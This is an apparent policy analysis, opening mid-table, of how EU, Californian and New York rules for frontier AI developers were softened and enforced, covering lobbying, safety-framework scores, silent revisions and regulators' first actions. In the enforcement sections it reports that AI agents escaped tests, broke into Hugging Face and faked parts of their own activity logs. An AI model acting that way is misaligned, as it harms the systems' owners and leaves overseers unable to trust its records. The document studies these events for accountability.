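| Outside assessment before release | Third draft: required unless the model could be "deemed sufficiently safe" | Required, with two exemptions | Google opposed making it compulsory |
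| Assessment of the safety framework | Second draft: reports every six months | Review every 12 months, or sooner for cause | Microsoft wanted reports only when needed |
| Number of parameters | Second draft: a detailed count | Two significant figures for the AI Office, a range for others | Google wanted bands |
| Protection of model weights | Third draft: a named minimum security level | The company sets its own security goal | Microsoft wanted less prescriptive measures |
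| Large-scale illegal discrimination | Second draft: a systemic risk to assess | Not among the four risks that every company must assess | Google and Microsoft wanted it optional, according to Corporate Europe Observatory |
| Sample inputs and outputs from tests | None | At least five for each evaluation | No known request |

The loss of the indicators was probably the largest change to accountability. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from December 2024, proposed conditional rules under which a company whose model had capability X would take measures Y, tracked by indicators Z. A company whose model could carry out expert-level hacking might have had to restrict that ability to vetted users and report what share of malicious requests its filters stopped. An official could then have compared that share with a target, whereas without a target the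 official has to argue about whether the filters are adequate.

Google's paper claimed that the indicators would create "perverse incentives". Microsoft gave a good example in *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft*, which its German subsidiary sent to the economy ministry on 10 February, according to the Bundestag (2025) register. Microsoft objected to requiring companies to commit a specific percentage of engineering hours. That figure would measure effort, so a company that automated its tests and found more problems in less time would score worse. The objection is convincing against bad indicators, but a measure of how often a safeguard fails would not have this flaw.

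A month later, the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had no indicators, and its chairs told readers not to expect any in the final version. They said they had sharpened the reporting commitments instead. Companies therefore have to explain more in writing but have fewer measurable tests to meet.

The drafters kept compulsory outside assessments, although Google argued that they contradicted the risk-based approach, exposed intellectual property and would create bottlenecks. Industry bodies still called them "burdensome" in March 2025, according to Slaughter and May's *AI Act's new GPAI code out finally*. Under the third draft, a company could avoid outside assessment if its model was "sufficiently safe". The final version is arguably stricter because a company must show this by comparison with a particular reference model. However, the exemption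 for companies that can't find an evaluator weakens the requirement.

The rights groups were most troubled by the treatment of discrimination. Corporate Europe Observatory reported that Google and Microsoft had asked in identical words to move large-scale illegal discrimination to a list of optional risks, and the third draft did so. Neither of the two short papers described above contains such a passage. Both companies sent German ministries longer papers in the same weeks, so its absence doesn't refute the report, but the claim rests on documents that the campaigners saw.

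According to Gilbert + Tobin's *EU's General Purpose AI Code*, the drafters argued that people use these models in more ways than a developer can know about, so the companies that build products on them should be responsible for protecting rights. This argument applies Teichmann's foreseeability criterion, and it is sound for many harms. It is less convincing for bias that a model acquired in training, which every hiring product built on it may inherit. The developer is best placed to look for that bias, but under the Code, its findings do not routinely reach the product makers.

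MEPs who had negotiated the Act protested that the drafts were "completely reinterpreting and narrowing" the law, according to ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025). Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice* reported that the seven signatories were alarmed that assessing risks to rights and democracy had become "entirely voluntary".

Torchio and Goodger are only half right to believe that the final Code removed this ranking of risks. The separate list of optional risks has gone, but every company must assess the four named risks, and whether it assesses discrimination depends on its own process for identifying others. Whistleblower protection and adequacy assessments, which they also describe as removed, lost their separate commitments, but the safety chapter still includes a ban on retaliation and a regular review of the framework.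 The number of commitments fell from 21 in the second draft to 18 in the third and 12 in the final Code, partly because the drafters merged them, so the count exaggerates what was lost.

### Who had the drafters' ear

Companies that make general-purpose models had better access to the drafting of the EU AI Code of Practice than anyone else. The drafters invited them to dedicated workshops that about 350 other organisations could not attend. Fifteen American firms made up nearly half of the reported guest list. In the larger meetings, participants had to submit questions in advance and vote on them. Civil society got its own workshop only after the third draft. Tech Policy Press' *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* reported that leading American companies also had exclusive access to the latest text near the end. Euronews (2025) reported that the US government's mission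 to the EU sent a letter opposing the Code.

Others judged the process less harshly. Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) reports that some in civil society praised it as inclusive but complained about its speed. Google complained to the Commission that other participants heavily outnumbered model developers, which was true of the meetings as a whole. Torchio and Goodger thought the Commission had mostly managed the process skilfully, though it became less open in its last months.

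The timing fits the lobbying account, since companies objected to the second draft in February and the March draft met several of their objections. But the drafters also had 336 written responses, and the companies' technical argument on indicators had some merit. Industry did not get everything, either. Outside assessment stayed compulsory, the AI Office still receives the more precise figures, and reports on a company's most capable models still need six-monthly updates. The final version also added the five test samples, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU Releases Final Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Company pressure probably explains part of the softening, and it had the most effect where a company's own judgement replaced a fixed rule.

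### What the American bills gave up

The state laws changed in similar ways. The summer 2025 version of SB 53 would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2030. The enacted version has no audit requirement, and its whistleblower section protects a narrower group of employees. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that the bill grew weaker after lobbying by the tech industry, losing safety and liability provisions. Newsom's veto of SB 1047 the year before must also have influenced the sponsors of SB 53, who had reason to give up provisions that might lead to another veto.

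Illinois has since adopted the yearly audit requirement, which starts two years earlier than the Californian bill proposed. This counts against the idea that such audits were too burdensome for any state to enact.

The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, barred large developers from releasing a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. California never had such a rule. Governor Hochul made her signature conditional on amendments that replaced most of the original act with California's approach. The amendments removed the ban and the coverage of distilled models, and apparently also the duty to keep test records detailed enough for the tests to be replicated.

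Hochul's complaint about a lack of specificity is strongest against the ban. "Unreasonable risk" is even harder to define than "appropriate", and the developer would have been the first to judge whether a risk met that standard. Yet the ban would have let the Attorney General sue a company for releasing a dangerous model even if the company had fully followed its own framework. The amended act does not replace that power.

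The amendments also added provisions, including coverage of models that are cheap to train and an office that can write detailed rules. New York thus weakened developers' duties but gave itself better means to supervise them.

### Three complaints that need different evidence

People who say that proportionality weakens accountability may mean that the risk tiers miss dangerous developers, that the duties within a tier are too loose, or that nobody enforces those duties. These failures have different causes and would produce different evidence.

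| Complaint | What one would expect to see if it were true | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers miss dangerous developers | Serious incidents and dangerous capabilities appear in models or companies below the thresholds; compute estimates and product descriptions fall just outside the heavier tier | Serious incidents come mainly from companies already in the top tier |
| Duties inside a tier are too loose | Companies with similar models produce very different documents, all of them lawful; developers raise their danger thresholds as models approach them; inquiries into poor practice find no breach | Authorities prove breaches of open-ended duties, or companies' documents converge on a demanding standard |
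| Authorities do not enforce the duties | Outsiders find plain breaches, such as missing documents, and nothing happens | Independent spot checks find few plain breaches, or authorities act on them quickly |

OpenAI was already in the top tier everywhere, so the break-in at Hugging Face does not suggest that the tiers missed a dangerous developer. The case supports the second complaint to the extent that a company could lawfully have decided not to report the break-in in California. New York City's hiring law is closer to an example of the third complaint, because state auditors found many possible violations that the city agency had missed.

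A lack of fines could mean that companies complied, that the duties were too vague to breach, or that the regulator never looked. Duties that leave no room for judgement can help separate these explanations. California's basic transparency report, for example, has seven items, and anyone can check whether a developer has published them. If developers omit items without consequence, vague wording cannot be the reason for the lack of fines. If they complete such lists but write little where the law lets them choose the detail, vague wording is the more likely explanation.

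The first complaint is harder to test because the developers that a tier misses report the least. Regulators may learn of a small firm's dangerous model only through an incident or an outside researcher, so a lack of reported problems is weaker evidence of safety below the threshold than above it. The EU could learn more by recording how often the Commission designates models below 10^25 operations and how it found out about them.

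The three problems also need different remedies. Powers to designate models would help cover developers the tiers miss, and minimum standards or a British-style burden of proof would help with vaguely worded duties. Stronger enforcement requires staff and political will. Abolishing the tiers and giving every company the same duties would cover the missed developers, but it would leave the wording vague and weaken enforcement further by adding hundreds of companies to the regulator's list.

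## What frontier developers publish, measured against their duties

If the duties within a tier are too loose, developers with similar models should be publishing very different documents, all of them lawful, and relaxing their own limits when those limits start to constrain them. Several research groups have scored these documents, and their results fit this prediction fairly well. But the groups measured companies against an ideal of good practice, or counted what they disclose, and did not test legal compliance, so a low score does not necessarily mean a company broke the law.

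### Who has signed the Code

The EU's Code of Practice is the nearest thing to a common standard for these documents, and signing it is voluntary. The table gives the signatories on the European Commission's list in September 2026, along with the other main developers:

| Position | Companies |
|---|---|
| Signed the whole Code | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, Cohere and ServiceNow, plus twelve others: Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs, WRITER, Bria AI, Pleias, LINAGORA, Fastweb, Domyn, Almawave, Dweve, Open Hippo and AI Studio Delta |
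| Signed only the safety and security chapter | xAI |
| Declined | Meta |
| No public position | Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Z.ai |

The list of signatories has shrunk. Euronews reported about 26 in August 2025. The European Commission listed 28 in April 2026, but only 21 by 1 August 2026, the day before the AI Office gained its enforcement powers. AI Studio Delta had joined and eight small firms, such as Accexible and Lawise, had left, but no frontier developer had. The list includes no explanation, and some of the eight may never have built a general-purpose model of their own.

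Signing the Code has advantages. The European Commission says it will concentrate on whether signatories follow the Code, and *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. This makes it odd that xAI accepted the chapter that demands the most work and refused the two lighter ones.

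### What companies commit to in their frameworks

Twelve companies published safety frameworks after a 2024 AI summit in Seoul, before California required any. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI scored all twelve on 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave each company a percentage on each criterion and published the quotation and reasoning behind all 780 scores.

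Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company that matched the best practice among the twelve on each criterion would score 54 percent.

| Area | Median score | Score from copying the best of the twelve |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
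| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

The gap is widest in governance, the area that probably needs the least new research. A company can appoint a senior risk officer without waiting for better tests, yet the median score for having one was zero. Only Anthropic described the role in detail. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept, often because it used words like "severe" without measurable criteria. Most companies were also vague about major decisions, including whether to pause development, writing that they "may consider" a step or would take it "as appropriate".

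These scores measure voluntary good practice. SB 53 requires large developers to describe their danger thresholds but not to give numbers, so a framework that scores 18 percent could be lawful. Stelling and colleagues checked whether a company had made each commitment in writing, but not how good the commitment was or whether the company kept it. Their benchmark came from an earlier proposal led by Siméon Campos, who also co-wrote the paper, so it reflects one group's view of good risk management.

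The median probably makes the industry look better than it is, because the sample leaves out developers with no published framework, such as Mistral and DeepSeek. Signing the Code also seems to be a poor guide to the quality of a company's public framework, since Anthropic and Cohere both signed it and their frameworks differ in quality.

### Grades from an expert panel

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers company conduct more broadly. Institute staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, using 37 indicators such as whether a company tests for dangerous abilities, and sent out a questionnaire, which five companies returned. Seven outside experts gave letter grades in six areas, weighting the indicators as they saw fit, though not every expert graded every area. The institute averaged the grades into scores with a maximum of 4.3. The table shows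 these scores beside each company's position on the Code.

| Company | Code of Practice | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | Signed | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Signed (Google) | C (2.01) | C+ | C |
| Meta | Declined | D+ (1.32) | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | No public position | D- (0.88) | F | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | No public position | D- (0.87) | F | D- |
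| xAI | Safety chapter only | F (0.65) | D- | D |
| DeepSeek | No public position | F (0.47) | F | F |
| Mistral | Signed | F (0.33) | F | F |

The top three companies all signed the Code, but so did Mistral, which came last. Meta refused to sign and came fourth. The comparison is also partly circular, because signing the Code is one of the 37 indicators. Answering the institute's own questionnaire is another.

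The institute gave the reviewers the relevant passages of the Code and the state laws as background but told them to use their own judgement. The grades therefore reflect seven experts' views of good practice, including on military contracts, which the frontier laws don't cover. The institute also campaigns for stricter rules. It took its indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI, so its grades for them don't independently confirm what Stelling and colleagues found.

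Only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblower policy. SB 53 requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel for whistleblowers but not to publish the policy behind it, so a company with an excellent unpublished policy would comply with the law and still get a poor mark for openness.

The Chinese firms' low marks also need careful interpretation. China requires algorithm filings and security assessments, but these go to officials rather than the public. The institute found no binding national rule in China that explicitly addresses frontier risks, so a firm that said nothing about dangerous capabilities would not breach Chinese law. Z.ai did sign the voluntary commitments from the Seoul summit, under which companies agreed to publish a safety framework, but it had not published one by June 2026. Mistral had made the same promise and had not published one either.

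### What nine developers said about their flagship models

The institute also set out what each developer had disclosed about dangerous-capability tests, next to the Code's requirement for state-of-the-art evaluations.

| Model | Biological and chemical weapons | Cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | Strong protections needed for known weapons; below the threshold for novel ones | About as capable as its predecessor |
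| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | High, below Critical | High, below Critical |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | Below the early-warning threshold | Past the early-warning threshold, below the critical level |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | High before safeguards, moderate or lower with them | Moderate |
| Grok 4.1 (xAI) | Test scores, but no risk level | Test scores, but no risk level |
| GLM-5 (Z.ai) | No details | One test score, not offered as a risk assessment |
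| V4 (DeepSeek), Qwen 3.5 Max (Alibaba Cloud), Large 3 (Mistral) | Nothing | Nothing |

The laws allow companies to use different scales, and even the four that reported most fully each used a different one. OpenAI's "High" and Meta's "high" have separate definitions, so a reader can't tell whether GPT-5.5 or Muse Spark would be more useful to someone trying to make a weapon.

The thin disclosures are harder to interpret. xAI's model card for Grok 4.1 is dated November 2025, six weeks before California's SB 53 took effect, so the duty to summarise risk assessments did not yet apply. Mistral signed the Code's safety chapter, and if its Large 3 model carries systemic risk, the company owes a Model Report to the AI Office but not to the public. Outsiders cannot distinguish a company that reported everything in private from one that ran no tests. Wright and colleagues had the same problem when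 they looked for bias audits of hiring software in New York City.

The institute reported that OpenAI finished its external testing only after a period of broad use by its own staff. This is probably lawful in both the EU and California, because the Code ties the full assessment to a model's release and SB 53 sets no date for outside tests.

### Where a company's text and the statute diverge

Companies also differ on how much harm they plan for. California's definition of catastrophic risk starts at more than 50 casualties or a billion dollars of damage. In the Future of Life Institute's comparison, Anthropic used almost the same figures in its Frontier Compliance Framework. xAI's framework of August 2025 started at more than 100 deaths. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets its danger levels, started at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.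 Google DeepMind gave no figure.

A model that could help someone kill 500 people would pose a catastrophic risk under California's SB 53, but that harm is smaller than the one OpenAI wrote its thresholds around. OpenAI published those thresholds in April 2025, before SB 53 existed, and may cover the gap in another document. If it doesn't, the Attorney General would have an easier case than one about whether a test was "appropriate", because the statute defines catastrophic risk.

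After SB 53's reporting duty had begun, OpenAI also told the institute that it had no written policy requiring it to notify any outside body about serious incidents. The duty binds OpenAI whether or not it has a policy, and the answer may have referred only to voluntary notices. But SB 53 also requires large developers to explain in their frameworks how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, which is hard to do well without saying who reports them to the state.

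### Disclosure for its own sake

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, is narrower because it scores how much developers reveal about their models. A company could therefore score well by describing a dangerous model in full. Transparency fell in 2025 after rising the year before, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

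This decline is weak evidence about the new laws. The EU's documentation duties began only in August 2025, and the state reports came later still. Much of the EU paperwork also goes to the AI Office, so it isn't counted in a public index. The decline is more useful as a baseline for what developers chose to reveal when almost nobody could compel them. It fits the view that voluntary openness is unreliable, though the average can also move when an index changes its questions or the companies it covers.

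### Changes that companies don't announce

Frameworks matter to regulators only while the promises in them last. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) measured how often companies change these promises without telling readers. The corpus contains 43 versions of the twelve companies' frameworks and whatever each company published to explain its revisions. Seven companies had issued more than one labelled version. Zhu followed 710 commitments across twelve revisions and counted a change as material if it altered the commitment's scope, its trigger, who must act, how strong the obligation is, what the company discloses, or what happens as a result.

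Suppose a company promises in its policy to test every model for hacking ability before release, and in the next version writes that it "may" do so. The change is announced if the company writes in its changelog that the cyber tests are now optional, partly announced if it writes only that it has updated its approach to cyber testing, and silent if it doesn't mention cyber testing there.

| Measure | Result |
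|---|---|
| Material changes that were silent | 30% |
| Material changes that were silent or only partly announced | 64% |
| Traced changes that weakened or removed a commitment | 75% |
| Weakenings that were silent or only partly announced | 70% |
| Strengthenings that were silent or only partly announced | 52% |

Companies varied in how they documented revisions. Anthropic has published a marked-up copy showing the changes in every revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy since version 2.2. xAI revised its framework four times and explained none of the revisions. Zhu's rate compares changes with a company's own account of them, so it leaves xAI out, and the most secretive practice in the sample doesn't count against the industry's figure. On nine occasions, a company replaced a file without giving it a new version label.

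The coding is the main weakness. An AI system from Anthropic's Claude family made the first pass, and nine of the 43 framework versions are Anthropic's own. Zhu then checked 244 of the 710 commitments individually. Three repeat runs agreed closely, but they used the same model and could share its mistakes. Reassuringly, most of Zhu's corrections favoured the companies, moving changes from silent to partly announced. The measure also gives every material change equal weight, so moving a reporting date counts as much as dropping a promise to stop training.

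None of this shows a breach. California requires a large developer to justify material changes to its framework, and the Code requires a changelog, but as Zhu reads them, neither rule requires a list of every changed commitment. If that is right, the EU changelog protects less than it seems to, because a company can explain its reasons without saying which commitments it dropped. Requiring a copy with the changes marked would fix much of this with almost no added burden.

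Earlier versions of a framework also need to stay available. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework has an itemised changelog covering four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, but the company withdrew the three earlier ones, so outsiders cannot check the changelog against them.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

A company can also weaken a promise publicly, as Anthropic did when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy. In earlier versions, Anthropic pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards for a dangerous model. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. That month, Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

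The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For models that could help someone make known biological or chemical weapons, Anthropic commits to keeping or improving its existing protections. It recommends that the industry meet a harder standard by making a strong argument that such models will not make individuals and small groups significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. When deciding whether to go ahead with a model, Anthropic may also consider how its risks and safeguards compare with its competitors'. If that comparison plays a major part, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the company's public mission, must approve the decision.

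A reasonable argument for this is that if the most careful developer stops alone, less careful companies will take over the frontier. But every company can make the same argument, and a standard that depends on competitors can sink to the level of the least careful one. The Future of Life Institute reported that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened their pledges to pause. OpenAI, for example, may relax its safeguards in response to other developers' releases if it says so publicly, overall risk does not rise, and its own protections remain stronger than theirs.

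The Future of Life Institute quotes Stuart Russell of Berkeley, one of its reviewers, as saying that companies now plan to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". This overstates what the policies say, since Anthropic's policy still requires safeguards and senior approval, but he is right that the companies have given up a firm commitment.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described voluntary safety rules as eroding before governments had put a durable alternative in place. SB 53 had by then been in force for six months, but its main safeguard is that large developers must follow the frameworks they write, and they may rewrite those frameworks if they publish and justify the change. The law therefore gives developers a reason to promise less, because a company can be fined for breaking a firm promise but not for replacing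 it with "may consider". There is no sign that this was Anthropic's motive.

The pledge may never have been enforceable. Anthropic keeps its Frontier Compliance Framework as a separate document, written to satisfy California and the EU, and says its scaling policy uses "catastrophic risk" in a different sense. The Attorney General would probably hold the company to the compliance document. Other developers could also put their more ambitious promises in a document the law doesn't enforce.

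The EU Code is harder to avoid in this respect because its stopping rule holds each signatory to the risk standard in its own framework. Anthropic could loosen its standard, but until it did, it would have to meet that standard even if a competitor acted recklessly.

### OpenAI's first Critical model

OpenAI's framework has faced a harder test because one of its models crossed the top threshold. Under the Preparedness Framework, a model is High if it makes existing routes to severe harm more dangerous, and Critical if it opens new ones. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.5 High rather than Critical for cyberattacks, partly because it could not independently produce complete, working attacks on well-defended real systems. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra was its first model at the Critical level.

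The steps around that decision were these:

- On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra would reach the Critical level, and paused internal work on the model that did not meet stronger controls.
- On 18 August, it said it had paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.
- On 3 September, two days after confirming the Critical rating, it began releasing Astra to selected organisations. It kept the full cyber abilities for a small group of testers.

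This is evidence that frameworks written by companies have some value. OpenAI gave a valuable product its most alarming label and accepted delays and a restricted release. No law had required it to create a Critical level. However, the framework does not account for all of the caution, because OpenAI had learned in July that its agents had probably broken into Hugging Face, which alone would have been a reason to slow down.

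The framework also left the most important decision to OpenAI. According to the institute's summary, the framework links the Critical level to a halt in development and requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm while development continues. OpenAI itself decided that its safeguards were sufficient. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence, but senior leaders can overrule it.

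If California's Attorney General thought the safeguards too weak, the state could seek to fine OpenAI under SB 53 for departing from its framework. To do so, it would have to show that the safeguards did not "sufficiently minimize" the risk, using a standard OpenAI wrote and evidence OpenAI holds. Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. The Illinois audit will help a little from 2028, since an auditor could check whether the advisory group saw the right evidence and whether anyone overruled the group.

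Developers can also change the threshold. Axios reported in August that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules after the Hugging Face attack. The new version might be stricter, but SB 53 would also let OpenAI raise the threshold for Critical so that Astra's successor fell below it.

A law could let companies define their own thresholds and still specify what must happen when a model crosses one, for example by requiring notice to the state and an outside test of the safeguards before release. SB 53 requires neither. The EU Code comes closer because it provides for outside evaluators and reports to the AI Office.

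## What regulators have done with their powers

By early December 2026, the AI Office had used only its mildest formal power, the request for information. As far as is publicly known, it had not evaluated a model, ordered a company to change anything or imposed a fine. California had sued OpenAI, but under general business and nuisance law that applies to companies of any size.

### The EU's sequence of powers

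The AI Office gained its powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes a set of tools that become more severe at each step:

| Power | What the AI Office can do | When it can do it |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information (Article 91) | Demand technical documentation, Model Reports and other evidence of compliance | When it needs the material to supervise a provider |
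| Evaluation (Article 92) | Test the model or appoint experts to do so, with access to the model and even its source code | When the provider's information is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risk |
| Required measures (Article 93) | Ask the provider to comply or to reduce a risk | When it finds non-compliance or a serious systemic risk |
| Restriction, withdrawal or recall (Article 93) | Have the provider limit the model's availability or take it off the market | In the most serious cases |
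| Fine (Article 101) | Impose up to 3 percent of worldwide yearly turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher | After a breach, or if the provider obstructs the other steps |

Suppose a provider claims in its Model Report that its model cannot carry out a real cyberattack. The AI Office doubts this and asks for the test records, but the provider sends only a summary. The AI Office appoints independent experts, who find that the model can break into well-defended systems when given better tools. The provider offers to restrict the model's hacking abilities to vetted customers. The Commission can make that promise legally binding and close the case without a fine. Christoph compares this procedure to one in EU competition law.

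The Commission doesn't have to go through every step before it fines a company. It can also fine a provider for ignoring a request, giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model. Article 101 caps fines for these failures at 3 percent of turnover, the same as for breaches of the main duties, not at 1 percent as Christoph states. Under a lower cap, a provider with something serious to hide might find it cheaper to refuse.

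Proportionality also applies when the Commission sets a fine. It must consider the gravity and duration of the breach and any commitments the provider made under the Code. It must hear the provider before imposing the fine, and the Court of Justice can cancel or reduce it.

The law firm WSGR says models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and it advises providers to record why they think a model qualifies for the later date. That is sensible, because the Commission treats a provider's further development of a model as part of the same model's lifecycle. A company might therefore argue that a version it updated in 2026 still counts as a model from early 2025.

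### Requests for information

WSGR reports that the AI Office has described informal "technical compliance dialogues" as its preferred first tool and may hold more of them now that it can compel answers.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, describes the office's approach before August as very cooperative. Providers of models with systemic risk had more to answer, because they also received questions about their additional duties.

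The security questions covered protection against model theft by people or other AI systems. The Commission also asked what access companies give outside evaluators, whether they act on the evaluators' recommendations, and how they monitor models after release. These details come from Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), which relays a report by the news site Euractiv. The question about evaluator access is well chosen because the answers will show what each company thinks the Code means by "adequate" access.

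The Commission did not name the recipients. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the requests had not gone to every provider because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with some. The Commission also sent questions about copyright to more than 30 companies. That is more companies than have signed the Code, so some recipients must be non-signatories.

On 6 November, the AI Office sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents in which their agents escaped from tests. It wanted to know how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe. Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that both companies had reported incidents but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). The AI Office had learned of some incidents from the press, and Virkkunen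 said that companies were sometimes unaware of what their own agents were doing. The Commission also asked how the companies had changed their safety practices, and about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026).

It is unclear whether the AI Act covers these incidents. The Act generally excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market, though not tests in real-world conditions. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that experts therefore think the Act doesn't apply, while a Commission official told Euronews that it could apply if a model escapes from a test and affects the EU market. The official's reading fits the Act's purpose, since a break-in harms its victim whether or not the attacking model is on sale. But a company facing a fine would have a serious defence. OpenAI and Anthropic filed reports anyway, although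 they may have done so as a precaution.

### How much power the AI Office really has

Christoph says the AI Office's powers are among the most far-reaching that any government has claimed over frontier AI, but calls the office significantly under-resourced. Its unit for models with systemic risk has few staff, and even fewer independent evaluators are qualified to test such models. He cites a recommendation by the policy group Pour Demain that the Commission have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

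The office also has more to do than when lawmakers designed it. The European Commission notes that the AI Office now enforces the transparency rules and the bans for some AI systems as well as models. These are systems whose provider also built the underlying model, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, and systems that are part of very large online platforms. Some officials may therefore have to examine chatbots instead of reading Model Reports.

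A shortage of evaluators could be a bigger obstacle than a shortage of officials. Under Article 92 the AI Office can demand access to a model, but it needs people who know how to test it, and many of them work for frontier developers or earn fees from them. The office has appointed Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford as lead scientific adviser to support testing and evaluation.

An open letter to EU leaders in November, which Uuk summarises, asked the Commission to follow its information requests with evaluations and, where necessary, market removal and fines. Information requests mostly produce more statements by the company. The signatories, who included Pour Demain, two members of the European Parliament and Stuart Russell, argued that the heaviest duties rely on what companies declare about themselves, so the EU should build the capacity to check claims about compute and test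 results.

The delay so far is not unusual for the Commission. The closest precedent is the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms and began to apply to the largest ones in August 2023. The Commission opened a case against X within months, but imposed no fine on any platform in the first year, as Christoph notes. It fined X in December 2025, about two years after opening the case. On the same timetable, a first fine under the AI Act's model rules would not come until late 2028, by which time the models at issue would be obsolete.

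### California's first year

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director of the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the Hugging Face break-in "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

Snow spoke before METR published its investigation on 26 August. Mission Local reports that METR found the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. This bears on SB 53's clause about deceiving the developer, because faking logs is much better evidence of deception than using an unapproved message board. It is not publicly known whether the office reconsidered.

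The EU received incident reports from OpenAI and Anthropic, while California's official position was that OpenAI did not have to report the year's most notorious incident. This suggests that the EU's wider definition of a reportable incident brings in more information, though it doesn't prove that the EU enforces its duty better.

OpenAI itself asked California to strengthen SB 53. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company wanted the law to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation for conduct that could breach a third party's security and expose confidential information, a description that would fit the break-in. OpenAI may have hoped to influence a rule it expected anyway, and it also wanted state laws to become the basis for a national standard, but by proposing the change it conceded that the present law has a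 gap.

SB 53 doesn't require the state's first anonymised summary of incident reports until 2027, so the public has had no official count for the law's first year. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues say implementation is just beginning, with basic choices still to make about how officials should sort incoming information. They also want California to make sure that developers report enough about serious incidents. One contributor to their report has since joined the Office of Emergency Services and others have gone to Anthropic and OpenAI, so the state is recruiting from the same small group of experts as the companies it supervises.

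### The lawsuit against OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation into the break-in and subpoenaed OpenAI in September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). He sued the company on 16 November. The caption of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, but not SB 53.

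California alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight, while assuring the public that it had strict controls. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but answered subpoenas with blog posts, public information and a few dozen redacted communications. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that the figure is the company's own count and does not mean 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

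OpenAI's spokesperson told NPR that California's lawsuit seemed to single the company out over a problem every major AI laboratory had identified, and that OpenAI had cooperated and would continue to do so (*California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). No court has yet ruled on any of the claims.

Bonta had good reasons to prefer the older laws. Under SB 53, he would have to show a breach of a specific duty, such as a failure to follow the safety framework or a misleading statement about catastrophic risk, which the law defines narrowly. The Unfair Competition Law covers misleading business statements of any kind. It also lets a court order OpenAI to change its conduct, and the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta wants the company to give up profits from its allegedly risky practices.

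SB 53 could still play a part in the case. The Unfair Competition Law covers "unlawful" practices, which can include breaches of other statutes, and a company's published promises can be evidence that it misled people. The state may therefore find the safety documents that SB 53 requires developers to publish more useful in an ordinary deception case than in enforcing SB 53 itself.

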